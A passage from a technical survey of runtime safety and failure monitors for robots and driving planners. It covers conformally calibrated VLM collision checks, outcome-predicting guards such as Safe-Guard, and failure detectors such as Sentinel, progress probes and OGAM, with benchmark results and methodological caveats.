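where $h$ determines how quickly the influence fades with distance. For each label, the local threshold $\hat q_{\text{loc}}(x)$ is the score below which 90% of the total weight lies.

These local thresholds have lost the guarantee, because the ranking argument treats all frames alike. A second set of calibration frames restores it. For each of these frames, the method calculates how far its score lies above or below its local threshold, then applies the conformal formula to the differences. The result is a single correction for each label, and the final threshold is

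$$\hat q_{\text{loc}}(x)+\hat q_{\text{corr}}.$$

If the local thresholds must be 0.04 higher to include 90% of the unsafe frames in the second set, the correction adds roughly 0.04 to the threshold in every scene.

### Results in simulated driving

Marques and colleagues tested the monitor in the CARLA simulator on scenarios that involved hard braking, walls and pedestrians on the road. SimLingo, a learned driving planner, proposed the paths. The 15,321 test frames, of which 2,489 were unsafe, came from scenarios that were not in the calibration data. The two VLMs were Qwen3-VL-8B and Cosmos-Reason2-8B. The table also shows the results of removing one part of the method at a time.

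| Version | Qwen: unsafe flagged | Qwen: false alarms | Cosmos: unsafe flagged | Cosmos: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM's own answer | 4.6% | 0.3% | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| VLM's own probabilities, taken at face value | 20.1% | 2.1% | 78.1% | 37.3% |
| Full method | 89.6% | 51.8% | 88.4% | 44.5% |
| Without the probe | 99.2% | 95.6% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Without separate thresholds for each label | 70.9% | 15.4% | 66.7% | 11.9% |
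| Without adapting to the scene | 77.5% | 27.7% | 80.5% | 30.4% |
| Without the two-dimensional map | 84.3% | 41.6% | 82.4% | 37.9% |

SimLingo had proposed all of these paths, so the shares of unsafe frames flagged are conditional coverage, as in the opening example. The full method came close to its 90% target with both models, but in doing so it raised false alarms on about half of the safe frames.

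The version without the probe catches almost every unsafe frame because it raises an alarm for almost every frame, so meeting the target is little evidence that a monitor is useful.

It is less clear that adapting to the scene makes the monitor better at telling safe paths from unsafe ones. The full method with Qwen has a balanced accuracy of 69%, compared with 75% for the version that does not adapt and 78% for the version without separate thresholds. Those two versions miss the coverage target, so a builder could not use them as they are. A builder could make them more cautious until they also flagged 90% and then compare false alarms, but the published figures don't include that comparison.

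Calibration reduces the share of passed frames that are unsafe. Of all the test frames, 16.2% are unsafe. Of those that the uncalibrated Qwen checker passes, 15.7% are unsafe, so its pass is almost useless. Calibration lowers this share to 4.0% for Qwen, and from 10.7% to 3.9% for Cosmos.

These risks are so high because the test scenarios were chosen to be dangerous. If only one frame in a thousand were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, the risk after a pass from the calibrated Qwen monitor would be about 0.02%. But the monitor would raise nearly 600 false alarms for each genuine one, compared with three in the test, and a car that braked for half of all safe frames could hardly drive. More than a third of the test frames received both labels, so a milder response to those alarms would reduce the problem but not remove it.

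### What the guarantee leaves out

The 10% limit is an average over unsafe frames, so it does not apply to any single scene or, as the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues showed, to any one kind of hazard. Mathematicians have shown that no method can guarantee a useful limit for every possible scene from a finite amount of data without further assumptions, so adapting to similar scenes is an approximation.

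The ranking argument also requires new unsafe frames to resemble the calibration frames. When they didn't in the CARLA test, the version that does not adapt to the scene missed 22.5% of unsafe frames with Qwen and 19.5% with Cosmos, about twice the permitted rate, although it has the same theoretical guarantee as the full method. The full method's miss rates of 10.4% and 11.6% are encouraging, but Marques and colleagues warn that their results are sensitive to the settings of the map and the weights, so the same settings may do worse on other scenarios.

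The frames are also not independent. All 40,455 frames in the study, including the calibration frames, came from 90 simulated drives, and neighbouring frames in a drive show nearly the same scene. Thousands of unsafe frames may therefore contain only a few dozen different dangerous situations. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) avoids this problem by treating a whole driving session as one calibration example, represented by its worst error. Frames within a session can then depend on each other in any way, provided that the sessions are comparable. This requires much more data, because $n$ now counts sessions. A builder needs at least nine sessions for a 10% limit and at least 99 for a 1% limit.

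The same method requires the builder to fix the whole procedure before calibration. For a VLM checker, that includes the model, the prompt and the way the software draws the path. If someone rewords the prompt after calibration, the monitor is using a threshold that was calibrated for a different prompt.

Finally, the labels cover only collisions within 2.5 seconds, so a path that runs a red light without a collision in that time counts as safe. Marques and colleagues would like to add violations such as failing to yield, but reliable labels for them are hard to obtain.

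### Forecasting trouble during a task

A VLM can also forecast risk without a drawn path or access to its internal state. In *Predictive vision-language monitoring for proactive safety in robot task execution* (Peña-Narvaez, Pérez-Rodríguez et al., 2026), one VLM writes the robot's plan, a condition that must stay true, such as a clear path, and a fallback, such as moving back. While the robot works, a faster VLM receives a single camera frame, the current action and the condition. It rates how likely the condition is to fail within the next second, on a five-step scale from "very improbable" to "very likely". If the rating reaches a set level, the robot stops, carries out the fallback and makes a new plan.

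The researchers compared this monitor with two others in simulation. In one task, a wheeled robot crossed a house where a person was walking, and in the other, a robot arm shared a table with a second arm. The results table shows the share of tasks completed when the person or second arm was on course to interfere in 80% of trials.

| When the VLM checks | Wheeled robot | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
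| After each action (Inner Monologue) | 17% | 21% |
| During the action, for a problem now (DoReMi) | 76% | 65% |
| During the action, for a problem in the next second | 89% | 72% |

A robot that ignored the person would succeed in about 20% of trials, so checking after each action did nothing to prevent collisions. Forecasting worked clearly better than checking the present for the wheeled robot, but for the arm the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

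When the researchers removed forecasting from their monitor, the wheeled robot's success rate fell to 18%, and they concluded that forecasting is the most important component. But DoReMi, which does not forecast either, reached 76%, so some other difference between the two monitors must explain much of the fall.

A much simpler forecast also did quite well. It divides the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured with a laser scanner, by the closing speed, and stops the robot if less than a second remains. The robot completed 18 of 27 trials in which a person was always on a collision course, and it never stopped unnecessarily in 30 trials without a threat. With the VLM monitor, it completed 148 of 200 trials in a harder test with three people. The tests differed too much to rank the two methods, but anyone who proposes a VLM for collision warnings should show that it beats this simpler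 rule under the same conditions. The VLM took 1.14 seconds on average to produce its first usable rating, which is longer than the one-second period it was meant to forecast.

The alarm level affected the success rate even in a shorter arm task with no threat of collision. All trials succeeded when "likely" triggered the fallback. With "neutral" as the trigger, 80% succeeded, because needless replanning confused the system about what it had already done. With "very likely", 67% succeeded, because the robot replanned too rarely to recover from its own planning mistakes. Each setting had only about 15 trials.

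Peña-Narvaez and colleagues say that their five ratings are not calibrated probabilities. Conformal calibration needs only ratings ordered from low risk to high, so a builder with labelled cases could use the same formula to choose the trigger. Calibration would not fix a gap in the conditions, however. The planning model selects which condition the monitor checks, and both models belong to the Gemini 2.5 family. If the planner does not identify a hazard, the monitor's prompt may not mention it.

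More capable models still have trouble with distance. Wang, Xu and Huang showed short simulated clips to three models from 2026 and asked whether the robot was about to hit a person, about to hit something else, or neither. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score using the robot's and the person's own cameras, 52% with colour-coded depth images. A human expert scored 61% with ordinary images from these cameras, and 76% with extra outside views. GPT-5.5 raised false alarms in 77% of near misses. An overhead map of everyone's movements reduced this to 34%, but with the map alone, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 detected very few imminent collisions with furniture and walls.

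In 50 clips of real people near a robot, GPT-5.5 did no better than chance at judging whether they were too close. The errors came from its distance estimates, which agreed with its verdicts in 49 of the clips but had a correlation of only 0.24 with the measured distances. Of 20 frames in which the person was more than two metres away, the model estimated less than one metre in six. A depth sensor would correct this error more directly than a better prompt.

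Vision-language models are better at detecting hazards that don't depend on distance, but they still often raise false alarms. The CLIP method of Greer and colleagues detected the hazard at some point in 92% to 99% of dashcam clips with an unexpected danger, such as an animal or smoke, depending on how they combined the prompts. It also raised at least one false alarm in 30% to 66% of normal clips. It often missed small debris, and it can't recognise flashing lights because it processes one frame at a time. It doesn't receive the planned path, so its output is the same whether the car is about to hit the animal or drive around it.

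General-purpose VLMs show similar weaknesses on other robots. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) found that several configurations missed many unsafe moments in recordings of mobile robots. For robot arms, *WAtcher* (2026) reports that ten general-purpose models reached at most 73.0% balanced accuracy, while a guard trained to judge actions by their predicted outcomes reached 94.2%.

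## Checking a motion by predicting its outcome

A path drawn on a camera image shows where the robot will go, but not what will happen to the objects it handles. If a gripper opens by a few millimetres while carrying a cup, the cup falls but the path looks the same. A monitor can detect this kind of hazard by predicting the result of a proposed action chunk and judging it before the robot moves.

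*WAtcher* describes Safe-Guard, a monitor of this type for robot arms. It works alongside a world-action model, a learned planner that predicts future camera images as well as actions.

### From commands to a risk score

The planner proposes commands in chunks of 16, and each chunk takes about a second to execute. One part of the planner generates video of the near future, and another part uses that video to choose the commands. To check a chunk, the system runs the video part again with the 16 commands fixed. This produces one low-resolution image per camera, showing how the scene should look when the chunk ends.

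The second run is necessary because the images from the first run don't show what these particular commands would do. On held-out cases, the first-run images raised Safe-Guard's balanced accuracy by 1.1 percentage points over using no predicted images, and the second-run images raised it by 4.8. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of hazards detected and the share of safe actions accepted.

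Safe-Guard itself is a small separate network, with 1.7 million parameters compared with the planner's billion. It receives the current camera images, the predicted images, the robot's joint positions and all 16 commands, but none of the planner's internal features. It gives each command a risk score $r_k$ between 0 and 1, and gives the chunk as a whole another score, $r_{\text{chunk}}$. The final score is the highest of the 17:

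$$\rho=\max\{r_1,\dots,r_{16},\,r_{\text{chunk}}\}.$$

Suppose the ninth command would knock over a bottle and scores 0.55, while the other scores are all 0.05. The average of all the scores is 0.08, but the maximum is 0.55, above the threshold of 0.40. The whole-chunk score is for hazards that no single command reveals, such as a gradual slip. Removing it lowered the share of hazards detected from 94.3% to 91.7%.

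If the final score reaches the threshold, the robot keeps its grip and moves back towards where the last accepted chunk began. It takes at most 16 steps, turning each joint by no more than about one degree per step. The planner then proposes a new chunk from fresh images. After three rejections in a row, the robot stops. The whole check adds 32 milliseconds to the planner's 92.

The scores are not calibrated probabilities. Three training runs of the same recipe led to thresholds of 0.40, 0.05 and 0.10, so a builder who retrains the monitor has to choose the threshold again.

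### Staging accidents to learn from

Demonstrations by skilled operators contain few accidents, so the researchers produced their own. Their software starts from a saved moment in an expert demonstration and alters the next chunk. It may shift the motion, speed it up, delay one arm or repeat an outdated command. Other alterations are meant to cause a specific accident, such as lowering the gripper into the table or opening it slightly while it carries something. The software then executes the altered chunk, nearly always in simulation, and records what happens.

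The label depends on the recorded events, because an altered chunk may be harmless. In one check, the researchers ran two fixed chunks in several scenes with the objects in different positions. The same commands caused contact in 79 of 160 runs.

A chunk counts as hazardous if the robot or something it holds makes an unintended contact, if an object drops more than three centimetres after the gripper loses it, or if a joint exceeds its limits. It also counts if a knife touches a person's hand or a sharp object comes within five centimetres of an animal. Failing at the task does not make a chunk hazardous.

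The contact rule, however, counts even a light touch as a hazard. A force of 1.25 newtons lasting four milliseconds is enough. Many of the "hazards" in the training data and simulated trials would therefore do no damage.

The resulting data set has 25,434 labelled windows, each pairing a situation with a proposed chunk, and 7,392 of them are hazardous. All but 618 come from the RoboTwin simulator, which covers two-armed tasks. Deliberately caused contacts and losses of support each account for about 44% of the hazardous windows. Knives and other sharp objects account for only 126 windows.

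The rules left 6.8% of the windows ambiguous. GPT-6-Astra reviewed these, and the researchers discarded the ones it could not settle. Two people labelled 300 random windows from video and agreed with the automatic labels on 95.7% of them.

### Detecting hazards in single chunks

The researchers tested Safe-Guard on 300 questions, each asking whether a given chunk would cause a hazard. In 100 cases it would, and in 200 it would not. Of the 200 safe chunks, 101 start from the same situation as a hazardous one, so a monitor can't answer correctly just by recognising a risky scene. A larger "blind set" contains 1,352 new windows, and a third test uses four tasks that the monitors never trained on.

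One of the competing monitors follows the design of *ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026), which is built around a separate world model. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Monitor | 300 questions | Blind set | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten frontier models, without training | 73.0% | – | – |
| Collision check with exact geometry | 75.3% | 72.2% | – |
| ContactGuard-style monitor | 89.6% | 87.9% | 70.8% |
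| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on the same data | 91.1% | 89.4% | 73.7% |
| Safe-Guard | 94.2% | 92.1% | 75.9% |

Most of Safe-Guard's lead over the frontier models seems to come from its training data. Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small VLM, reached 91.1% after training on the same windows, with the predicted images and a drawn path as extra inputs. Safe-Guard's main advantage over this VLM is speed. It judges a predicted outcome in 3 milliseconds, while the VLM takes 170.

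On unseen tasks, Safe-Guard scores only about 75%, where guessing would score 50%. It also has trouble with new kinds of accident. When the researchers left one type of hazard out of the training data, Safe-Guard detected 61% of the cases of that type on average, and only 44% when the missing type was gradual slips.

The monitor detects a smaller share of the hazards in the planner's own proposals than in staged accidents. An earlier version detected 84% of the hazards in held-out staged windows and 74% of those in chunks that the planner proposed. The 74% figure is the conditional coverage and is based on 96 hazardous chunks.

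### What the frontier models missed

The ten frontier models received the current images, the robot's joint positions and the commands, with an explanation of every number, but not the predicted images. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 73.0%, GPT-6-Astra 72.5%, Gemini 4 Argon 70.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 63.3%.

The models' results depended heavily on how the commands described the motion. In the single-arm tasks, the commands state directly how far the gripper moves, and seven of the ten models judged collisions with more than 88% balanced accuracy. In the two-armed tasks, the commands are joint angles, so the model has to work out where the grippers will end up. The GPT models detected 10 or 11 of the 17 collisions of this type, and no other model detected more than 5.

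Collisions caused by small clearances were even harder to predict. In seven questions, a mug's body would hit the rack as the robot hung up the mug, and seven of the models missed every case. The two models that detected most of these collisions also flagged about two thirds of the safe attempts.

With knives, the models had the opposite problem. Eight of them detected every case in which the knife would touch a person's hand, but seven of those eight also flagged at least 12 of the 14 safe cuts. Those seven apparently responded to the knife and ignored where the hand was. The eighth, Gemini 4 Argon, flagged two safe cuts.

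Combining the models did not help, because they often missed the same hazards. Averaging all ten models' probabilities gave a balanced accuracy of 69.0%, lower than the best single model's. At least eight of the ten missed the same 26 hazards, and the earlier version of Safe-Guard detected 22 of these.

The researchers then gave the three best models more information, one step at a time. GPT-6-Astra's score rose from 72.5% to 75.5% with the predicted images, and to 78.0% when it also received an image with the gripper's path drawn on it. Adding a description of the task, the labelling rules and one example per category raised the score to 81.0%, the best result of any frontier model. With all this information, it detected 86% of the hazards and flagged 24% of the safe chunks.

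On the same 200 windows from unseen tasks, this better-informed GPT-6-Astra scored almost as well as the earlier Safe-Guard (74.4% compared with 77.0%). It detected 43 of the 57 hazards, compared with Safe-Guard's 36, but it also flagged 27% of the safe windows, compared with 9%. A general model may therefore be nearly as accurate as Safe-Guard on a task that has no accident data. But it is much too slow to check every chunk, since the three models typically took 21 to 48 seconds to answer.

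### Preventing hazards while the robot works

A monitor that rejects chunks at random also prevents some accidents, because the robot does less. The researchers therefore compared monitors that rejected the same share of chunks, 5.4%, except for a perfect detector, which replayed every chunk in the simulator and rejected exactly the hazardous ones. Each monitor ran in the same 160 simulated trials of four tasks, including stacking blocks and hanging up a mug.

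| Monitor | Trials with a hazard | Trials with the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 132 |
| Random rejection | 35 | 130 |
| Safe-Guard without predicted images | 23 | 134 |
| ContactGuard-style monitor | 21 | 135 |
| Safe-Guard | 13 | 137 |
| Perfect detector | 5 | 140 |

A larger run used 400 trials and the version of Safe-Guard that scored 94.2% on the questions. The share of trials with a hazard fell from 27.0% to 10.8%, compared with 15.3% for the ContactGuard-style monitor. On the four unseen tasks, it fell from 29.8% to 17.3%. Task success rose slightly in both cases.

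The same 400 trials also show what prediction adds to a geometric check, which ran alongside the earlier version of Safe-Guard. Each monitor rejected just under 7% of chunks. The geometric check had the exact shape and position of every object, which a real robot would have to estimate. The table sorts the hazardous trials by what went wrong first.

| Monitor | Contact | Loss of support | Total |
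|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 56 | 108 |
| Geometric check | 11 | 49 | 60 |
| Safe-Guard | 14 | 25 | 39 |
| Both | 9 | 27 | 36 |

The geometric check prevented slightly more contacts than Safe-Guard, but it did little to prevent objects from falling because geometry doesn't show whether a grip will hold. Predicted images help most with these hazards, raising balanced accuracy by 7.9 points for losses of support, compared with 2.6 for contacts.

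In this run, the planner proposed 9,936 chunks with Safe-Guard in place, and 178 of them were hazardous. Safe-Guard rejected 146 of the hazardous chunks and 520 safe ones. Of the 9,270 chunks it passed, 32 were hazardous, which lowered the risk per chunk from 1.8% to 0.35%. A trial consists of about 25 chunks, so the remaining risk adds up to a hazard in nearly one trial in ten.

Most rejections were false alarms, as in the opening example, but each caused only a short retreat of about 1.4 seconds. A builder can reduce hazards by accepting more retreats. In the 160-trial test, lowering the threshold from 0.40 to 0.30 raised the share of rejected chunks from 5.4% to 9.8% and cut the share of trials with a hazard from 8.1% to 5.6%.

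The researchers also staged three hazards for a real robot arm: a bottle in its path, a cup near the edge of the table, and an approach that aimed three centimetres too low. Without a monitor, 43 of 60 runs ended in a toppled bottle, a fallen cup or a hard contact with the table. That number fell to 19 with a collision check based on a depth camera, 11 with the ContactGuard-style monitor and 6 with Safe-Guard. In 60 runs without the hazard, Safe-Guard raised false alarms in 3 and the depth-camera check in 9.

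This success depended on both simulated and real data. Safe-Guard trained first in simulation and then on 258 windows from the real robot, with labels that a person checked. A version trained only on the real windows left 23 hazards, and one trained only in simulation left 25. Safe-Guard left 6 in 60 runs, so its true hazard rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 20%. That rate applies only to scenes arranged to cause these particular accidents.

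### Why a perfect detector still leaves hazards

The perfect detector left 5 hazardous trials because it checked only what happens during each chunk. A robot may set a block down slightly off balance, so that it tips over only after the chunk ends. Every chunk passes, and by the time the block starts to fall, there may be no action that would save it. The safety value function in the staircase example avoids this mistake because it accounts for everything that can still happen.

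To find out how often this happened with Safe-Guard, the researchers replayed the moment before each hazard in the 39 hazardous trials, with the robot holding still. If the hazard occurred anyway, an earlier chunk must have set it up.

| Cause of the first hazard | Trials |
|---|---|
| Safe-Guard accepted a chunk that caused it | 22 |
| An earlier accepted chunk had set it up | 12 |
| It began during a retreat or stop | 2 |
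| Unclear | 3 |

Better detection within the chunk could therefore have prevented at most 25 of the 39. Preventing the other 14 would require a monitor that looks further ahead, or a safer retreat. Looking further ahead is difficult with predicted images, because on the real robot they blur after about 0.3 seconds. An image predicted for the end of a one-second chunk shows at best the rough layout, not the contact.

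### Sharing the planner's video model

Safe-Guard makes its predictions with the planner's own video model, so Safe-Guard and the planner may both miss a hazard that this model can't predict, as *WAtcher* acknowledges.

The researchers tested a separate world model as a replacement and retrained Safe-Guard with each source of images. The table gives balanced accuracy on held-out staged windows and on the planner's own proposals.

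| Source of the predicted images | Staged windows | Planner's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| No predicted images | 84.9% | 80.2% |
| Separate world model | 87.6% | 83.0% |
| Planner's own video model | 89.7% | 85.3% |
| Simulator (the true outcome) | 93.6% | 89.9% |

The shared model did better in both columns. The second column is more relevant, because it covers actions that the planner chose itself.

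But this is weak evidence that sharing is harmless. The separate model has the same design as the planner's video model, started from the same weights and learned from the same demonstrations, so it probably makes many of the same errors. It also predicted poorly, as its images were no closer to the real outcome than an unchanged copy of the current image, by a standard measure of image similarity. A fairer test would use a good world model with different training and count how many of the planner's hazardous motions each version of the monitor accepts.

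Safe-Guard has some protection against bad predictions because it also receives the current images and the commands. Its balanced accuracy on the 300 questions was 92.0% without predicted images, compared with 95.7% for the same recipe with them. Replacing the predicted images with those of an unrelated case lowered the score by 10.9 points, while replacing the commands lowered it by 36.8 points.

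These direct inputs still come from the planner's cameras and joint sensors. Gao and colleagues point out that a shared fault in sensing, modelling or timing can undermine both the decision to allow an action and the fallback. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) recommends that predictions inform the safety system but remain separate from the part that enforces limits. That part should also check that the observations are recent, the world model applies to the situation and the fallback is feasible. Combining Safe-Guard with the geometric check partly follows this recommendation. The combination reduced hazardous trials only from 39 to 36, but the geometric check would keep working if the video model's predictions were wrong.

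### Other ways to predict and judge

ContactGuard is more independent than Safe-Guard because its world model is separate from the planner and it needs only the camera images and the proposed commands. Half a second before the gripper closes, the world model predicts the situation half a second after it closes, as a list of numbers instead of an image. A linear probe, trained on roughly 250 labelled grasps per task, estimates the chance that the grasp will fail. If the estimate is too high, the robot stops before it touches the object. The check takes about 22 milliseconds.

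To check whether ContactGuard's alarms were justified, Zheng and colleagues had the robot pause for five seconds with its gripper open after each alarm and then carry on, so they could see whether the grasp failed. Over 200 live attempts with a cup, a box, a pencil and a towel, ContactGuard flagged 82 of the 94 grasps that failed and 13 of the 106 that succeeded. Letting the robot continue after an alarm is suitable only when failure is harmless, as a failed grasp usually is. The results therefore concern task failure and provide little evidence about danger.

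A probe has to learn in advance what counts as a failure, whereas a language model can get this from the instruction. *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a system called FOREWARN. The planner generates six different plans, and a separate world model predicts the outcome of each. A VLM, fine-tuned to interpret these predictions, describes each outcome in words, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle", and then chooses the plan that best suits the instruction.

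FOREWARN raised success rates on three tasks from 10–30% to 70–80% with familiar instructions. A simple classifier that judged the same predictions did equally well. Then the researchers changed the instructions, for example by mentioning that the cup's handle was covered in oil. FOREWARN still succeeded in 60–80% of trials, but the classifier fell to 0–20% because it kept choosing the grasps that used to be right. Each figure comes from only 20 trials.

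Wu, Tian and colleagues also used FOREWARN to accept or reject single plans. Under the changed instructions, it rejected 78% of the bad plans and accepted 73% of the good ones. Most of its errors came from inaccurate predictions by the world model. FOREWARN takes 3.7 seconds to choose among six plans, which is too long for a check on every chunk, and it always chooses one, even if all six are bad.

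*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) omits the prediction step. A pretrained model receives the instruction, the camera images, the robot's state and a chunk of five commands, and a small network judges the chunk from that model's internal features. The training labels come from a critic, a network that estimates how much future reward a robot can expect. A chunk is "invalid" if this estimate falls below a threshold, after a further reduction for chunks that precede a collision or drop. An action that is merely unhelpful can therefore be invalid too.

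On about 100,000 test chunks, Pre-VLA passed only 2% of the invalid ones and rejected 4.9% of the valid ones. These figures measure agreement with the critic. The robot's performance improved much less, with average success in simulation rising from 30.8% to 37.6%. Choosing at random among several proposed chunks brought no consistent gain. In a sample of 60 failed attempts, Pre-VLA had approved about half of the chunks. Sun and colleagues did not report how many collisions or drops Pre-VLA prevented.

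One check takes 184 milliseconds. When Pre-VLA rejects an action chunk, the planner proposes another, up to a limit of five. If all of them fail the check, the robot executes the one with the highest predicted value. This keeps the robot moving, but Pre-VLA can therefore never stop it, even after rejecting every proposed chunk.

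## Watching the robot for signs of failure during execution

The perfect detector in the *WAtcher* trials still left some hazards because it judged each action chunk separately. A monitor that follows the whole run can also use evidence that builds up over many chunks, such as an arm that keeps changing direction or a task that is taking too long. Most such monitors look for signs of task failure rather than danger.

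### Changing plans and stalled progress

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sentinel, which combines an action-consistency test with a VLM that checks progress. Sentinel monitors planners that generate action chunks partly at random, so they can propose different actions for the same scene.

The consistency test uses the overlap between successive chunks. Suppose a planner proposes 16 actions, the robot executes 8 of them, and the planner then proposes 16 more. The last 8 actions of the old chunk and the first 8 of the new one cover the same moments. If the old chunk passes a box on the left and the new one passes it on the right, something may be wrong. But two single chunks can also differ by chance, so Sentinel samples many chunks each time and compares the two sets. It adds up the differences over the run,

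$$\eta_t=\sum_{i} D(\bar\pi_i,\tilde\pi_{i+1}),$$

where $\bar\pi_i$ is the earlier set of proposals for the overlap, $\tilde\pi_{i+1}$ is the later set, and $D$ is a statistical distance between them. Sentinel raises an alarm when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs.

A robot that steadily puts an object in the wrong place passes this test. To catch such failures, a VLM watches the video of the run so far and judges whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply, which Agia and colleagues consider acceptable because a stalled robot rarely needs an immediate response. The VLM needs the video, since GPT-4o flagged every run of a box-closing task, successful or not, when it received only a single image.

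In simulated tests where most failures were of this steady kind, the consistency test alone detected 44% of them. Adding the VLM raised this to 93% and increased the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. On a real robot that pushed a chair, the two together detected all 10 failures and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 successful runs.

Sentinel also avoids treating everything unfamiliar as a failure. When the researchers changed the size of the box, the planner still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three monitors that measured how unfamiliar the images were flagged all of these successful runs as failures, while Sentinel's consistency test flagged 7%.

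FIPER, the system in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), combines the unfamiliarity of the observations with the spread of the proposed actions. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested these two parts separately on the VLA π0.5. On tasks the monitors had not been trained on, the AUROC of the observation part fell from 0.87 to 0.66. The AUROC of the action part did not fall, at 0.79 on all tasks and 0.84 on the new ones.

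### Signals inside the planner

Sampling many chunks is slow for a large VLA. The monitor in *SAFE* (2025) instead reads the features in the VLA's last layer, which takes less than a millisecond. A small network, trained on successful and failed runs of several tasks, turns these features into a failure score at every step. In simulation, the better of two versions had an average AUROC of 0.78 on tasks it had not trained on, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative.

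The training labels cover whole runs, so every step of a failed run counts as a failure, including the normal steps before anything went wrong. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, try to correct this without labelling individual steps. They train the monitor so that the highest score in a failed run exceeds the highest score in a successful one. They also find the sharpest rise in each failed run's score and train the monitor to give a higher average score after that rise than before it. The monitor's alarms came close to the moments people had marked as the start of the failure.

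Progress probes need no failed runs at all. Bhardwaj and colleagues train a linear probe on successful demonstrations to estimate the share of the task that remains, $\hat\zeta_t$. The monitor compares this estimate with the share that should remain after time $t$ if a successful run lasts $\mu$ on average:

$$s_t=\hat\zeta_t-\left(1-\frac{t}{\mu}\right).$$

If successful runs average 20 seconds, 40% of the task should remain after 12 seconds. If the probe estimates that 70% remains, the score is the difference, 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds its threshold. In simulation, the probe separated failed runs from successful ones about as well as a fine-tuned VLM with 4 billion parameters (AUROC 0.909 vs. 0.922). The VLM took about half a second per estimate, while the probe took a small fraction of a millisecond.

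If a gripper closes short of a bowl, the planner may have got the bowl's position wrong or closed the gripper too early, and a single score doesn't show which. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) breaks the planner's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. It names a feature only if a recorded fact, such as "the gripper closes next", is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, and it checks the name on new runs. Its monitor, MIND, raises an alarm when the pattern of named features resembles past failures, and lists the features that contributed most.

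MIND detected failures about as well as a monitor that used all the activations. Its explanations were less reliable. A language model wrote them from the features, and they gave the right type of failure for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. On a real robot, the main version of MIND did not clearly beat guessing. The operator had ended failing runs about two seconds after they went wrong, so the recordings contained little failure data to learn from.

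### Working through an alarm rule

*OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) monitors a VLA's visual attention, meaning how strongly each part of the camera image influences the next action. For the instruction "put the bowl on the plate", it measures the shares of attention on the bowl and plate, on the strongest competing object, on all other objects and on the gripper. It then compares how these four shares change over time with how they changed in a successful run of the same task. The comparison allows for differences in speed, so a slower run that goes through the same stages still matches.

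OGAM computes two scores from this comparison. The first rises when attention departs from the successful pattern. The second stays high if the run never completes the pattern, for example when the robot stalls. Either score can trigger a stop under the same rule.

Darwish and colleagues set the threshold for OpenVLA using its 63 successful runs. At each moment, they measured how many standard deviations each run's score was above the average for that task. They then found the highest level each run sustained for three seconds. The threshold was the $\lceil 64\times0.95\rceil=61$st smallest of these 63 levels, 1.99.

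Suppose that successful runs have an average score of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that both stay constant. The alarm level is then 0.30 + 1.99 × 0.05, or about 0.40. A new run might go as follows:

| Time | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.52 | None, because the first 2 seconds don't count |
| 6 s | 0.45 | The three-second timer starts |
| 7 s | 0.37 | The timer resets |
| 9 s | 0.46 | The timer starts again |
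| 12 s | 0.48 | The robot stops, because the score has stayed above 0.40 for 3 seconds |

The required duration keeps a brief detour from stopping the robot, but it also prevents OGAM from stopping any run before 5 seconds. In one recorded failure, OpenVLA's attention shifted to a plate when it should have been on a bowl and a drawer. The score was too high from the two-second mark, and OGAM stopped the run at 5.0 seconds.

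Darwish and colleagues tested four VLAs on ten simulated kitchen tasks, with 130 reworded instructions for each VLA and a limit of 20 seconds per run.

| Planner | Failures detected | Successful runs stopped | Median time of stop in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 (4.8%) | 10.3 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 (4.3%) | 9.6 s |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 (2.9%) | 11.5 s |
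| π0.5 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 (4.2%) | 5.0 s |

The rate of false stops is close to 5% because the researchers chose the threshold to produce that rate. They tested each successful run against a threshold calculated from the others, but all the runs came from the same tasks, with the objects starting in the same places. Successful runs in a real home would vary more. The detection rates are also uncertain. For example, with 11 detections out of 11, the true rate for π0.5 could be as low as about 75%.

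Most of the failures OGAM missed were physical near-misses, in which the planner attended to the right object but the gripper failed to grasp it. Other signals did better on some planners under the same stopping rule, but none detected at least 87% of failures on all four.

OGAM, Sentinel and SAFE all set their thresholds on successful runs. This can limit false alarms, but it doesn't limit the share of failures the monitors miss. Marques and colleagues calibrated their collision monitor on unsafe cases, so its guarantee limits the share of unsafe cases it misses, not false alarms.

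### What a good AUROC can hide

A monitor's AUROC doesn't show how many alarms it raises or when. The progress probe had a high AUROC of 0.909, but with a threshold that flagged 5% of successful runs, it detected only 19% of failures by halfway through the run and 64% by the end. On average, its detections came 60% of the way through.

Some late detections may show only that the run has taken too long. In the 20-second example, the share of the task that should remain after 30 seconds is −50%, so the score is high even if the probe estimates that the task is nearly finished. A builder should therefore compare any such monitor with a simple timer. Ahmed and colleagues did this with a timer that raised an alarm once a run had lasted longer than 95% of successful runs. Depending on the planner and tasks, the timer's median delay after the failure began was 49 to 158 steps, compared with 10 to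 28 for MIND.

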